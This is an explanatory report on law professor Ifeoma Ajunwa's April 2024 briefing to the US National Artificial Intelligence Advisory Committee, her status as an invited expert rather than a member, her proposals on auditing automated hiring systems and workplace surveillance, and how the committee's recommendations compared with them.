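# Ifeoma Ajunwa and the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee

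## The committee and Ajunwa's role as an invited expert

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, briefed the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) on 16 April 2024 as an invited expert on AI and workers. She was not a member of the committee and does not appear on any of its official rosters, the latest of which dates from January 2025.

NAIAC is a panel of people from universities, companies and nonprofits who advise the US President on AI. Congress provided for it in a 2020 law, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints its members. Ajunwa studies how employers use technology to choose, monitor and measure workers. She is the founding director of Emory's program on AI and the future of work, and she wrote *The Quantified Worker* (2023), a book about AI in the workplace. Her field overlaps with part of what the committee covers, so a reader who sees her name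 on an agenda could easily mistake her for a member.

### How the committee works

The committee's legal basis is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a large defense bill. The Act created the National AI Initiative, a program to coordinate federal AI research, promote trustworthy AI and prepare the workforce for AI, and an office to run it. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the committee after consulting the White House science office, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of Defense, Energy and State.

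Congress gave the committee thirteen subjects to advise on. Many concern the Initiative itself, such as its management, progress and balance of funding. Two are close to Ajunwa's work. One is the workforce, where the committee is to consider AI in job training, the loss of jobs to technology, and training for people who face barriers to employment. The other is "accountability and legal rights", where it is to consider how to oversee AI systems, who is responsible when one violates existing law, and how to protect individual rights without holding back innovation. Congress did not mention automated hiring systems, meaning software that screens, ranks or interviews job applicants, but the Act's question of responsibility applies to a hiring system that discriminates.

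Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), the committee works "solely as an advisory body", and its recommendations to the President are not binding. It must report to the President and several congressional committees at least once every three years. Congress set a deadline of 1 January 2022 for the first report, but the Commerce Department did not appoint any members until April 2022, and the report came out in May 2023.

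A second statute, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, governs how the committee meets. It generally covers any committee that the President or an agency sets up or uses for advice, provided at least one member is not a federal employee, as the Congressional Research Service's Marchsteiner explains in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures*, meetings must be open to the public, and the government must announce them in the Federal Register, its daily journal of official notices, unless the President decides otherwise for reasons of national security. Interested people may attend, appear before the committee or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. Congress exempted NAIAC from the section of the act under which advisory committees expire automatically unless renewed.

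The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, provides the committee's day-to-day support. NIST put the yearly cost at about $750,000 plus the time of two full-time staff. One of its employees, the designated federal officer, calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn the session.

### What a member can do that an invited expert cannot

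The charter gives the fullest account of membership, but the Commerce Department filed it on 13 September 2024, five months after Ajunwa's briefing. The provisions most relevant here, on appointment by the Secretary, the committee's advisory role and open meetings, come from statutes that were already in force in April 2024.

Only the Secretary can appoint members. Anyone may nominate a candidate, and the Secretary must consider suggestions from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientists, and the defense and law enforcement communities. The committee has between 9 and 35 members, who generally serve three-year terms. After two consecutive terms, a member must wait a year before serving again. Members are unpaid but may claim travel expenses. Members chosen for their own expertise who do not already work for the government become "special government employees". They are subject to conflict-of-interest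 law and must complete ethics training and file a confidential financial disclosure each year.

In return, members decide what the committee tells the President. They count toward the quorum, without which the committee cannot act, and they deliberate and vote on its documents. They also staff its working groups, small teams that each organize briefings and draft documents on one subject. The full committee must discuss and agree on a working group's recommendations before they go to the White House.

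These documents do not all have the same authority. A recommendation is advice for government action, a finding is a statement of what the committee learned, and proceedings are a record of a briefing. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list of the committee's work, includes the proceedings among the "non-decisional documents". The committee's published record can therefore include an outside speaker's views that the committee has not endorsed.

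The agenda for 16 April 2024 makes it fairly clear that Ajunwa was an invited expert, not a committee member. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (2024) described the purpose of the meeting as having "invited guests brief the full Committee", and called the briefers "outside subject matter experts". Ajunwa was one of four panelists in an hour-long session on workers. The agenda identifies the moderator, Trooper Sanders, as a "NAIAC member", and lists Ajunwa with her Emory program and her book. The moderators of the afternoon's other panel, on AI in science, are also labeled as members, but none of the nine panelists across the two sessions is.

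An invited expert has no vote, does not count toward the quorum and is not an author of what the committee later adopts. Her formal status is close to that of any interested member of the public, who can watch the meetings and send in written comments, but she also gets to address the members directly as part of the program. This can affect the committee's work. In the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the members wrote that their public panels had "directly influenced" their documents. But this is the committee's own account of its panels in general, and it does not establish what any one speaker contributed.

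The director of NIST may formally appoint "non-voting subject matter experts" to assist the committee from time to time under the charter, whose wording here resembles the agenda's and could cause confusion. Such an appointment is more than an invitation to speak, and the agenda does not indicate that Ajunwa held one. It would not have made her a member either, because the charter explicitly excludes these experts from membership and deliberations.

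### The rosters

The Commerce Department named the first 27 members on 14 April 2022, and Ajunwa was not among them. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* gives the full list. Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI became chair and James Manyika of Google became vice chair. The other members included Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, Amanda Ballantyne of the labor federation AFL-CIO, and two law professors, Daniel Ho and Frank Pasquale.

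The membership list closest in time to her briefing is at the front of the Year-Two Insights Report, from May 2024. It has 23 names, all from the original 27. If Ajunwa had joined the committee around the time she spoke to it, her name should be there, but it is not.

Four more people joined in September 2024: Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer; Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the federal personnel office; Angie Cooper of the nonprofit Heartland Forward; and Christopher Howard of Arizona State University. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in its announcement that they followed "the first 27 appointments" of 2022, which makes an unannounced appointment in between unlikely.

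The latest roster is an archived copy, from January 2025, of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *National AI Advisory Committee* web page. It lists 29 people with the dates of their terms. Two of them had left early in 2024, so 27 were then in office. The page omits Zoë Baird and Yll Bajraktari, both appointed in 2022, so it could also omit other former members. As a check, the appointment announcements together name 31 people, and Ajunwa is not among them.

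The committee also has a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement, which Congress required. Its ten members had terms from April 2023 to March 2026 and included a deputy to Miami's police chief, an executive of the data company Palantir and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. Ballantyne served on both bodies, which together had 40 named members. Ajunwa is not one of them, and she does not appear in the working groups either. The group on AI in work and the workforce, which would have suited her best, had four members in January 2025: Ballantyne, Sanders, the psychologist Fred Oswald and Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS.

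Ajunwa's biographies are consistent with this. The one at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she is a faculty associate, is the most useful because it is recent enough to include a 2026 teaching award. It lists testimony to Congress, advice to the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and work with the International Labour Organization and the OECD, but not NAIAC. The American Law Institute's *Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa* page adds a talk to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and also does not mention NAIAC. The *Bio* page on her website is detailed enough to list a past seat on the board of Cornell's prison education program, but it does not mention the committee either. That page is weaker evidence because it still describes *The Quantified Worker* as forthcoming, so it may be older than the briefing.

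Ajunwa's biographies mention neither a seat on the committee nor the April 2024 briefing. Since the briefing was on the committee's agenda, an omission from the biographies cannot show that she had no dealings with the committee. But a seat on a panel that advises the President is more significant than one afternoon's session, and academics seldom leave such posts off their biographies. The rosters are the main evidence, and the biographies give no reason to doubt them.

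Ajunwa holds appointments outside the US government. She is a member of the Scientific Panel on AI and Economic Inclusion at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an international research organization, according to its *Ifeoma Ajunwa* page. She is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars who work to clarify US law, and a founding board member of the Labor Tech Research Network, a group of scholars who study the ethics of AI at work.

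### Whether the committee still operates

On 28 January 2025, in the first days of the second Trump administration, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) voted for a draft report to the new government, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The draft, *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump* (2025), covered ten areas of policy, starting with the workforce. The members described it as the start of a "sustained dialogue" and offered to meet the administration's officials. The committee advises both the President and the National AI Initiative Office, and its members urged him to staff the office fully.

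Of the 27 members in office in January 2025, 23 had terms ending in April 2025. The other four, who joined in September 2024, had terms ending in September 2027. The Secretary could have reappointed the 23 for a second term, but no public announcement shows that this happened. Without reappointments or new members, the committee would have shrunk to four people, fewer than half of the nine its charter requires. The subcommittee members' terms ended in March 2026.

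The government has not abolished the committee, though. NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members* of 18 April 2025 listed NAIAC among ten "existing" advisory committees and invited candidates. A later, undated NIST bulletin repeated the invitation and added that members might advise on topics in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The charter runs until September 2028 unless the government ends or renews it sooner.

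The most recent official information is on NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, which the agency updated on 22 July 2026. It listed no scheduled meetings. NIST was still taking nominations, but it no longer published members' names there and asked readers to email for a current list. On this evidence, the committee exists in law, but it is doubtful whether it has enough members to function or has met recently.

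Other bodies now advise the White House on AI, including the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose plans for AI policy the American Institute of Physics has covered. In October 2026, President Trump announced another, a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. There is no public sign that either body has formally replaced NAIAC, whose duties Congress set in law.

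Because of the gap in published rosters, the evidence on whether Ajunwa was a member is strong up to January 2025 and weaker after that. No announcement of her appointment has appeared since then, and nothing in her 2026 Harvard biography suggests one. Only NIST's member list, which is available on written request, would confirm who sits on the committee today.

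## What Ajunwa told Congress and the EEOC, 2020 to 2023

Ajunwa had testified to federal bodies for years before she briefed the committee. She testified to the EEOC, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, in 2016, to a House subcommittee on workers' civil rights on 5 February 2020, and to the EEOC again on 31 January 2023. Her written statement to the House, *Prepared Testimony of Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, J.D., Ph.D* (2020), covers hiring, surveillance and health data. Her 2023 statement to the EEOC, *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, covers only hiring. She set out the legal detail on hiring in two law review articles, published in 2020 and 2021.

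### How hiring software shuts people out

An automated hiring system can exclude people before it scores anyone. Ajunwa and a co-author tried to apply for a part-time job at a major retailer and found that they could not submit the online form without claiming unlimited availability. That rule most affects people who care for children or relatives, who are more often women. A man in Massachusetts could not complete a form because its menu of graduation years did not go back far enough to include his. Ajunwa told the EEOC that most such systems keep no record of applications that people could not finish.

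Exclusion can also come from the data. An employer supplies the résumés of its best workers, and the software finds what those résumés have in common, then ranks new applicants by the same features. If most of the best workers are white men, features more common among white men will score well, even though nobody has entered race or sex into the system. Lawyers call such a feature a proxy. In Ajunwa's best-known example, a system picked the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two most relevant features. Most Jareds are white men, and lacrosse is an expensive sport found mainly at well-funded schools in affluent areas. She got the story from a lawyer who audited the system, and she names neither the vendor nor the employer, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how common the problem is.

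Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a better-documented case. According to the 2018 news reports that Ajunwa cited to the House, the company's engineers trained models to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women's colleges. Ajunwa thought the likely cause was training on mostly male résumés, though she said this was not certain. She also found the episode useful because the software had quantified a gender disparity, which is harder to do with human managers.

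Ajunwa grew more critical of automated video interviews between the two hearings. These systems score applicants on their words, voice and, in some products, facial expressions. In 2020 she warned that software trained mainly on white men could misread everyone else. By 2023 she wanted a ban, and compared the practice to phrenology, the discredited idea that skull shape reveals character.

Esther Lander, an employment lawyer at Akin Gump, objected at the same House hearing that managers are biased too, and that software may be less so. According to the official record, the House Committee on Education and Labor's *The Future of Work* (2021), she argued that a screen built on job-related criteria removes the implicit bias of someone reacting to a name or a face. She added that no published study had found software more likely to discriminate than paper-and-pencil tests.

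In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021), Ajunwa reported research favorable to hiring software, including Kuncel, Ones and Klieger's analysis of 17 studies, in which a simple equation beat human judgment of applicants by at least 25%. She accepted "at face value" that automation may improve on human decisions, but argued that it still needs legal oversight because people choose what the software measures and how, and because the law forbids a discriminatory screen even if a manager would have done worse. This seems right as a point of law, but it does not settle the policy question, because rules that discouraged employers from using a fairer tool could leave applicants worse off.

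### Why an applicant struggles to prove it

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it gives a rejected applicant two ways to sue. One is disparate treatment, which requires proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The other is disparate impact, where the applicant shows that a practice had an unequal effect on a protected group but does not have to prove intent.

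Federal agencies use the four-fifths guideline as a rule of thumb for disparate impact. They compare each group's pass rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 men and 40 women pass the screen, the ratio is 40% divided by 60%, or 0.67. It would reach 0.8 if 48 women passed.

The 0.67 ratio is evidence of an unequal effect. If the screen treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap this wide among 200 applicants less than 1% of the time. With only ten applicants of each sex, six men and four women passing would give the same ratio, but chance could easily explain it. The ratio does not prove that anyone intended to discriminate or that the employer broke the law. An employer can defend the screen by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.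 Lander told the House that this usually means a validation study, which for most AI tools would be a statistical check that people who score well on the screen also do well at work. Even then, an applicant can win by pointing to another method that would serve the employer as well with less discriminatory effect.

This comparison depends on knowing who applied. Suppose that 40 of the 100 women never got past the availability page and left no record. The employer's files would then show 60 women applying and 40 passing, a rate of 67%, which is higher than the men's 60%. The screen would have excluded the same women, but the data would no longer show the disparity. This is why Ajunwa emphasizes record-keeping.

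Two lawsuits in her 2021 article show how such claims fail. Warren Gladden, a Black applicant, sued NASA over a résumé-scoring system called Resumix. NASA testified that the system did not consider race, gender or age, and in 2011 the court dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The system could still have used proxies for those traits, but Gladden had no data to check. Alireza Vazirabadi told Denver Health on its online form that he was over forty and spoke Farsi. The hospital hired two younger people, and in 2018 a court found that his claim rested "solely on conjecture". In both cases, an outsider could not tell whether the employer had done anything wrong.

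Companies have used trade secret claims to resist disclosing how their algorithms work, and a researcher who tests a system from the outside may face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Ajunwa's main legal proposal is a third way to sue under Title VII, which she calls discrimination per se. The applicant would point to a feature of the hiring system that looks egregiously discriminatory, such as a proxy for race or a demand for unlimited availability. The employer would then have to use its own audit results to prove that the feature does not discriminate. The applicant would no longer need statistics that only the employer holds.

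In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, Ajunwa (2020) proposed that an employer's failure to audit its hiring platform and correct any disparate impact could count as prima facie evidence of intent to discriminate, which is enough to establish intent unless the employer rebuts it. She borrowed the reasoning from tort law, under which people can be liable for carelessness. She also considered giving applicants a right to see the file of information that the software used to judge them.

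Ajunwa deliberately did not define how egregious a feature has to be, leaving the courts to set a standard case by case. Much American law has developed this way, but employers would face years of uncertainty about which features are safe. It is also unclear who could create the new claim. In 2023 she asked the EEOC to consider it, but the agency can issue only guidance under Title VII, as its former chair Jenny Yang explained at the House hearing, so Congress or the courts would have to act.

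Lander answered that existing law is enough. The 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures already require a validation study to describe what a test measures, so in her view a vendor cannot hide behind a "black box". James Comer, the subcommittee's senior Republican, also thought that current protections were broad enough to cover new technology. In 2023 Ajunwa herself asked the EEOC to announce that the guidelines govern hiring algorithms. But Lander acknowledged that they "don't come into play" unless there is adverse impact. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will check for adverse impact, which an employer may never find if it loses the records of failed applications.

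### Audits, records and certification

Ajunwa told the House that the law should require audits that check a system's results for unlawful bias, both by the employer and by an outside body. She modeled the internal audits on those in finance and workplace safety, where companies already inspect themselves. By 2023 she had concluded that internal audits "are not enough" and that the EEOC should require independent ones, conducted by the agency itself or by firms it certified. She also wanted the agency to build its own auditing software, an idea she developed in *Automated Governance* (2023).

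To make audits possible, she would require hiring systems to keep unsuccessful and unfinished applications. Auditors would also need data on applicants' race, sex and age. At the House hearing she said that employers could not compel applicants to disclose protected information. A year later, in the 2021 article, she proposed making disclosure mandatory, with an electronic version of the old "tear-off sheet". The system would hide the answers from whoever makes the hiring decision until that decision has been made. This would produce much better data, but people would have to disclose sensitive details to apply for a job.

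Under Ajunwa's proposal, employers that passed regular outside audits could display a Fair Automated Hiring Mark in job advertisements. She modeled the mark on LEED, the private certification for green buildings. Teams of lawyers and software engineers or data scientists would conduct the audits. To protect trade secrets, auditors would promise confidentiality, so they could examine a proprietary algorithm without publishing it.

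On cost, Ajunwa replied that employers adopt these systems to save time and money, and that a company which must supervise its human recruiters must also supervise its software. Neither testimony includes an estimate of what an audit would cost, so it is unclear how much of the saving would remain, especially for a small firm using a vendor's product. But the duty to check is not entirely new. Lander herself told the House that employers are responsible for the tools they buy and should insist on seeing the vendor's studies of adverse impact, a good practice that Ajunwa would make compulsory.

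A more serious worry, which Ajunwa raised herself, is that audits will be too narrow to mean much. Her example was the video-interview company HireVue, which announced the results of an outside audit in January 2021. The auditor had examined only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, not the custom ones built for particular employers. She wrote that this might be "the best argument against third party auditing". A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it inspects also has a reason to be lenient. Ajunwa hoped that job applicants would expose a worthless certification mark, but this is hard to reconcile with her own argument that applicants can rarely detect the bias.

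New York City has since tried a version of the idea with Local Law 144, which was still a bill when Ajunwa discussed it in 2021. The law requires employers using certain hiring tools to publish audits showing how applicants of different races and sexes fare. Tanigawa-Lau, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits. The ACLU of Florida criticized the audits as incomplete evaluations of discrimination and noted that the law covers only a limited set of tools. Statistics on race and sex also would not show the problem facing the older man stuck on the graduation menu. Ajunwa had made a related complaint about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 federal bill that would have required companies to assess their algorithms but not to keep hiring records.

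### Federal enforcement in 2026

Much of Ajunwa's program relies on the EEOC, and the agency's policy on disparate impact has since moved sharply away from hers. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September the EEOC instructed its offices to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. The order could not repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still take such claims to court themselves. But if the 2025 instructions still stand in 2026, the main federal agency responsible for enforcing that provision in private employment is not pursuing these claims.

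This matters more in hiring than in most areas. Yang told the House that rejected applicants typically do not know why they were rejected, and that the EEOC can investigate on its own initiative when an individual has too little information to complain. A private plaintiff starts without that help and faces the problems of proof that defeated Gladden and Vazirabadi.

In 2021, Ajunwa warned that the EEOC was vulnerable to changes of administration. Her example was an Obama-era rule requiring employers to report pay by race and gender, which the agency's acting chair halted in 2017. She thought a private certifier would be better protected from politics. Yet when she spoke to the EEOC in 2023, she gave the agency the central role. The later change in policy makes her caution look well founded, although a voluntary certification mark could not replace the power to investigate an employer that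 refuses to take part.

### Surveillance and health data

Ajunwa is also concerned with how employers measure workers after hiring them. She uses the term "quantified worker" for someone whose employer constantly measures their suitability, output and health. Employers have long watched their staff. In the 1800s they hired Pinkerton detectives to infiltrate unions, and Henry Ford had a team that monitored his workers' private lives. Ajunwa told the House that employers can now collect more information, through location tracking, keystroke logging and even microchips under the skin. She pointed to a 2015 California case in which a woman said her employer had fired her for deleting an app that tracked her around the clock. The case settled in the worker's favor, which Ajunwa credited to California's worker protection laws. She said no federal law protected workers from excessive surveillance.

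Ajunwa and her co-authors, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, proposed an Employee Privacy Protection Act that would confine monitoring to the workplace and to job tasks, and ban it when workers are off duty. Workers could not sign the protection away. Critics might say this interferes with freedom of contract, since some people would accept monitoring in return for a job. Ajunwa replied that an employee who has "no true choice" has not really agreed to anything. Her argument is persuasive for workers with few other offers but less so for those who can bargain.

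Her argument about health data began with workplace wellness programs, which offer services such as health assessments and help with quitting smoking. Some employers had added genetic tests. A 2017 House bill would have exempted these programs from the Americans with Disabilities Act's limits on medical examinations and from the limits on collecting genetic information in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008. Ajunwa opposed the change. A genetic test shows a tendency toward a disease, but an employer may read it as a prediction. The result may also be unreliable. In one study she cited, nine laboratories gave different answers for the same type of test at least 18% of the time. Employers had also abused medical testing in the past. In a 1998 case, workers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory had their blood and urine tested for the sickle cell gene, syphilis and pregnancy.

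Ajunwa called GINA "relatively toothless" because it allows no disparate-impact claims. That is a little strong, since two workers won a $2.2 million award under it in 2015 against an employer that had demanded their DNA to find out who had left feces in the workplace. But an open demand for DNA is easy to prove. A disparate-impact claim would help against a policy that quietly disadvantages people with a certain genetic trait, which is harder to prove.

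Her second proposed law, the Employee Health Information Privacy Act, would extend health privacy protection to data from wellness programs and from fitness trackers used at work. It would restrict employers' and vendors' access to the data, let workers ask for their records to be destroyed when they leave, and allow the data to be sold only with the worker's consent. The consent requirement is weaker than its wording suggests because, by Ajunwa's own account of the employment bargain, workers may not feel free to refuse.

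## What the committee recommended before the briefing, 2022 to April 2024

When Ajunwa spoke to the committee on 16 April 2024, it had been publishing advice for almost a year. Its members already agreed with her that hiring software can discriminate and that outsiders struggle to prove it. But they mostly wanted the federal government to organize itself better and enforce existing law, while she wanted new legal duties for employers. Four members came much closer to her view in an addendum to the first report.

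### The Year 1 Report

The committee first met in May 2022 and issued NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) a year later, with 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions.

One recommended action was to spread the use of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, federal guidance for identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. Adoption is voluntary under NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*. The committee wanted the President to order at least three agencies to try the framework and report back within a year. For companies, it suggested training and shared good practice, along with the stronger incentives of federal contracts and funding. If the government bought only from companies that had adopted the framework or something similar, adoption would become nearly mandatory for some private employers.

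In a footnote, the members gave a "hiring profile" as an example of how to adapt the framework to a particular use. This was about as close as their advice on the framework came to Ajunwa's subject. But the framework is a method for managing risk. It does not require employers to let an outside body check their results, and it gives rejected applicants no new claim in court.

Much of the report concerns who runs AI policy inside the government. The National AI Initiative Office had lacked a director since August 2022, and the committee wanted the President to fill the post and give the office at least six full-time staff. It also proposed a chief responsible AI officer for the whole government, a senior AI official in each agency, and an Emerging Technology Council. The council, possibly under the Vice President, would have civil rights as one of its three main concerns. The members had evidence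 that agencies were neglecting existing duties, since 36 of 40 major agencies had not published the AI plans that a 2019 executive order required.

The section on civil rights enforcement overlaps most with Ajunwa's work. NAIAC warned, as Ajunwa had, that people and civil rights agencies often cannot see what data a company's tool uses, how it treats proxies for race or sex, or how its results differ between groups. To strengthen investigations, the committee backed the Justice Department's request for at least $4.45 million to hire more staff. The department listed one attorney in its program on civil rights and AI. The committee also wanted agencies to bring in technologists and consider wider use of civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over documents or information before any lawsuit.

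Such a demand would help the government, but it would not give evidence to an applicant suing alone, as Warren Gladden did over NASA's résumé software. Ajunwa's proposal would have required the employer to produce its audit results in court. Choosing the Justice Department also limits the effect on hiring, because under Title VII it sues state and local governments, while the EEOC sues private employers. The committee's own appendix lists the EEOC's existing power to subpoena employers. In private hiring, a lack of legal powers was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than not knowing which employers to investigate, which audits and record-keeping would help with.

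The report's workforce chapter has little on workers' rights. It recommends improving federal labor statistics, training and recruiting government staff with AI skills, and easing immigration for technical experts.

### The four members' addendum

Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale thought this was not enough. Haven directs the research institute Data & Society, O'Sullivan ran the AI company Vera, and Ballantyne led the AFL-CIO's technology institute. In a joint statement at the back of the report, they wrote that they had tried to anchor the committee's work in a "foundational rights-based framework". Their model was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had issued in October 2022. They called the report's reference to the Blueprint "insufficient".

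In the statement, they called on Congress to legislate, starting with data privacy, and asked for "participatory, public interest audits" and impact assessments, with ways to remedy harm. They also wanted new protections for workers, especially people in low-wage and insecure jobs who are increasingly hired, monitored and fired by algorithmic systems. The committee later described the statement as a case for a rights-based approach "including worker rights and participation".

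Most of this is consistent with Ajunwa's views. Like her, the four members considered existing law inadequate and saw audits as part of the answer. But they did not say who would conduct the audits, whether employers would have to pay for them, or what would happen after a bad result, all of which she had worked out in some detail. They were also speaking for themselves, not giving the committee's advice. Data & Society republished the text as *Member Perspective*, with a notice that the views are those of individual members. The other 22 of the committee's 26 members at the time had not signed it.

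### From the addendum to a recommendation

The same four people formed a working group on rights-respecting AI. *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) set out a proposal that the committee discussed on 12 September 2023. The document was explicitly not a recommendation, but in October the full committee issued a recommendation under the same name.

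NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023) addresses a gap in the NIST framework, which lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. The committee advised federal agencies to set that tolerance by the standard that AI "cannot be used in ways that violate civil rights". An agency might then conclude that even the best available technology is too risky to use. The committee said each agency should also define what algorithmic discrimination looks like in its own field, with examples, and explain how private companies can reduce it. It added that regulators need enough technical skill to investigate, and suggested specialist offices, possibly modeled on the Federal Trade Commission's new Office of Technology.

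This was a gain for the four members, since the whole committee now put civil rights first in its advice on the framework. But the recommendation left out their calls for audits, legislation and new protections for workers. In it, the committee said that private employers must obey existing civil rights law and that agencies should guide them and, where necessary, take them to court. Ajunwa had also asked the EEOC for guidance and technical capacity, but unlike the committee, she wanted employers to test their systems before anyone complained.

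Audits reappeared in December, when NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed an "AI Auditing Framework" among the subjects for a new institute at NIST. A common auditing method would have helped with Ajunwa's worry that companies choose audits too narrow to mean much, but it would not by itself have made any employer commission an audit.

### Incident reports, training and disclosure

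In November 2023 the committee recommended that the government pilot an adverse event reporting system, through which developers, organizations that use AI and the public could report harm from AI already in use. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, who include the committee member Daniel Ho, point out that health care and transportation have long had such systems, and argue that some AI risks become apparent only after release. A month earlier, the committee had proposed a federal rapid response team in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023). The team would catalog AI incidents, among other tasks.

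For hiring, incident reports are a weaker tool than the record-keeping Ajunwa proposed, because they work best when somebody notices the harm. A hospital can usually tell that a device has failed, but an applicant who cannot get past an online form may never learn that it excluded other people too. Reports could still expose a faulty product that many employers use.

Both workforce recommendations of autumn 2023 were about skills and careers. In October, the committee recommended a "moonshot" to help adults who need a second chance at education and work. It cited evidence that generative AI improves the output of middling performers in tasks such as writing, and hoped that this, together with hiring based on skills, would open more jobs to them. In November, it recommended a national campaign to support older workers, veterans and caregivers. The campaign would challenge myths about who works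 in technology and build career paths with industry.

Ajunwa's examples of exclusion also involve older workers and caregivers, but training would not get them past an application form that shuts them out. The committee was addressing a different problem, job loss and the need for new skills. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) had cited polling on workers' fear that technology would make their jobs obsolete. Both problems are real, but an employer could support everything in the two workforce recommendations without changing how it screens applicants.

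The three recommendations of February 2024 came from the subcommittee on AI and law enforcement. A 2020 executive order requires federal agencies, with some exceptions, to publish inventories of how they use AI. By the committee's count in 2023, 13 of 23 large agencies with known AI uses had not done so. NIST's *Archived Information* (2025) gives the titles of two recommendations to narrow the exceptions, one for common commercial products and the other for sensitive law enforcement uses. The third recommendation was to require public policies on the use of high-risk AI.

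From this kind of disclosure, the public learns that a system exists and what rules govern it. An audit complements disclosure by testing whether the system treats people fairly. The February recommendations were about government agencies, so they would not have directly affected a private company's hiring software.

The table compares the committee's main proposals with Ajunwa's. The committee's proposals were all advisory, so the third column shows what would have followed if the government had accepted them.

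| Proposal | Who would have to act | Voluntary or binding | Effect on private employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider use of the NIST framework, May 2023 | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies in the pilot, voluntary for most companies | Through federal contracts and funding |
| Civil rights enforcement, May 2023 | Justice Department and other civil rights agencies | Enforcement of existing, binding law | Only if an agency investigates |
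| Rights-respecting use of the framework, October 2023 | Federal agencies | Agencies set their own risk limits within civil rights law | Through guidance and enforcement |
| Adverse event reporting, November 2023 | Federal government, to run a pilot | An opportunity to report | They could file reports or be the subject of one |
| Workforce programs, October and November 2023 | Federal government | Voluntary for companies | Through partnerships |
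| Disclosure of AI use, February 2024 | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies | None directly |
| Ajunwa's hiring proposals, 2020 to 2023 | Employers, with the EEOC checking | Binding, apart from the certification mark | Direct |

Their different roles partly explain the difference. The committee advises the President, who can direct federal agencies but cannot create a new duty under Title VII. Ajunwa was addressing Congress, which can create one, and the EEOC. But the committee could still urge the President to seek legislation, as the four members had done, and it did call for laws on other subjects. In the Year 1 Report, it asked Congress to authorize an international AI research institute and give it at least $60 million over five years.

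### Whether the committee cited Ajunwa

The committee's members could have used Ajunwa's articles and testimony, which were public well before their first report. None of the seven notes in the October 2023 recommendation on civil rights cites her. The only academic work in them is an article by Pasquale, who helped draft the original proposal. The Year 1 Report's notes on the NIST framework, federal leadership and civil rights enforcement do not cite her either. She is not among the 21 outside experts whom the committee thanked in that report, although one of them, Karen Levy, also studies the surveillance of workers.

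These documents are the closest to her field. Their notes don't show whether the committee cited her elsewhere, and members may have read her work without citing it.

The committee had other sources for its views on civil rights and labor. In June 2023 it heard from the NAACP, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and other rights groups, and held a session with seven union representatives, including two from the AFL-CIO. The committee's published list of speakers for its second year includes Ajunwa for only one session, the April 2024 briefing.

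### President Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI, and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee issued a statement supporting it. In May 2024 the committee listed nine of its ideas alongside matching government actions. Every agency was to have a chief AI officer, several agencies were to adopt the NIST framework, and a White House AI Council resembled the Emerging Technology Council the committee had proposed. Other matches concerned computing resources for researchers, immigration, federal AI talent, international cooperation and climate research.

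The ninth idea was the four members' addendum. The committee matched it with the order's commitments to civil rights and workers, and with a March 2024 memo from the White House budget office that required agencies to assess AI systems affecting people's rights or safety before using them. Ajunwa wanted employers to check their systems in advance too. The list does not include the plan to expand civil rights enforcement at the Justice Department.

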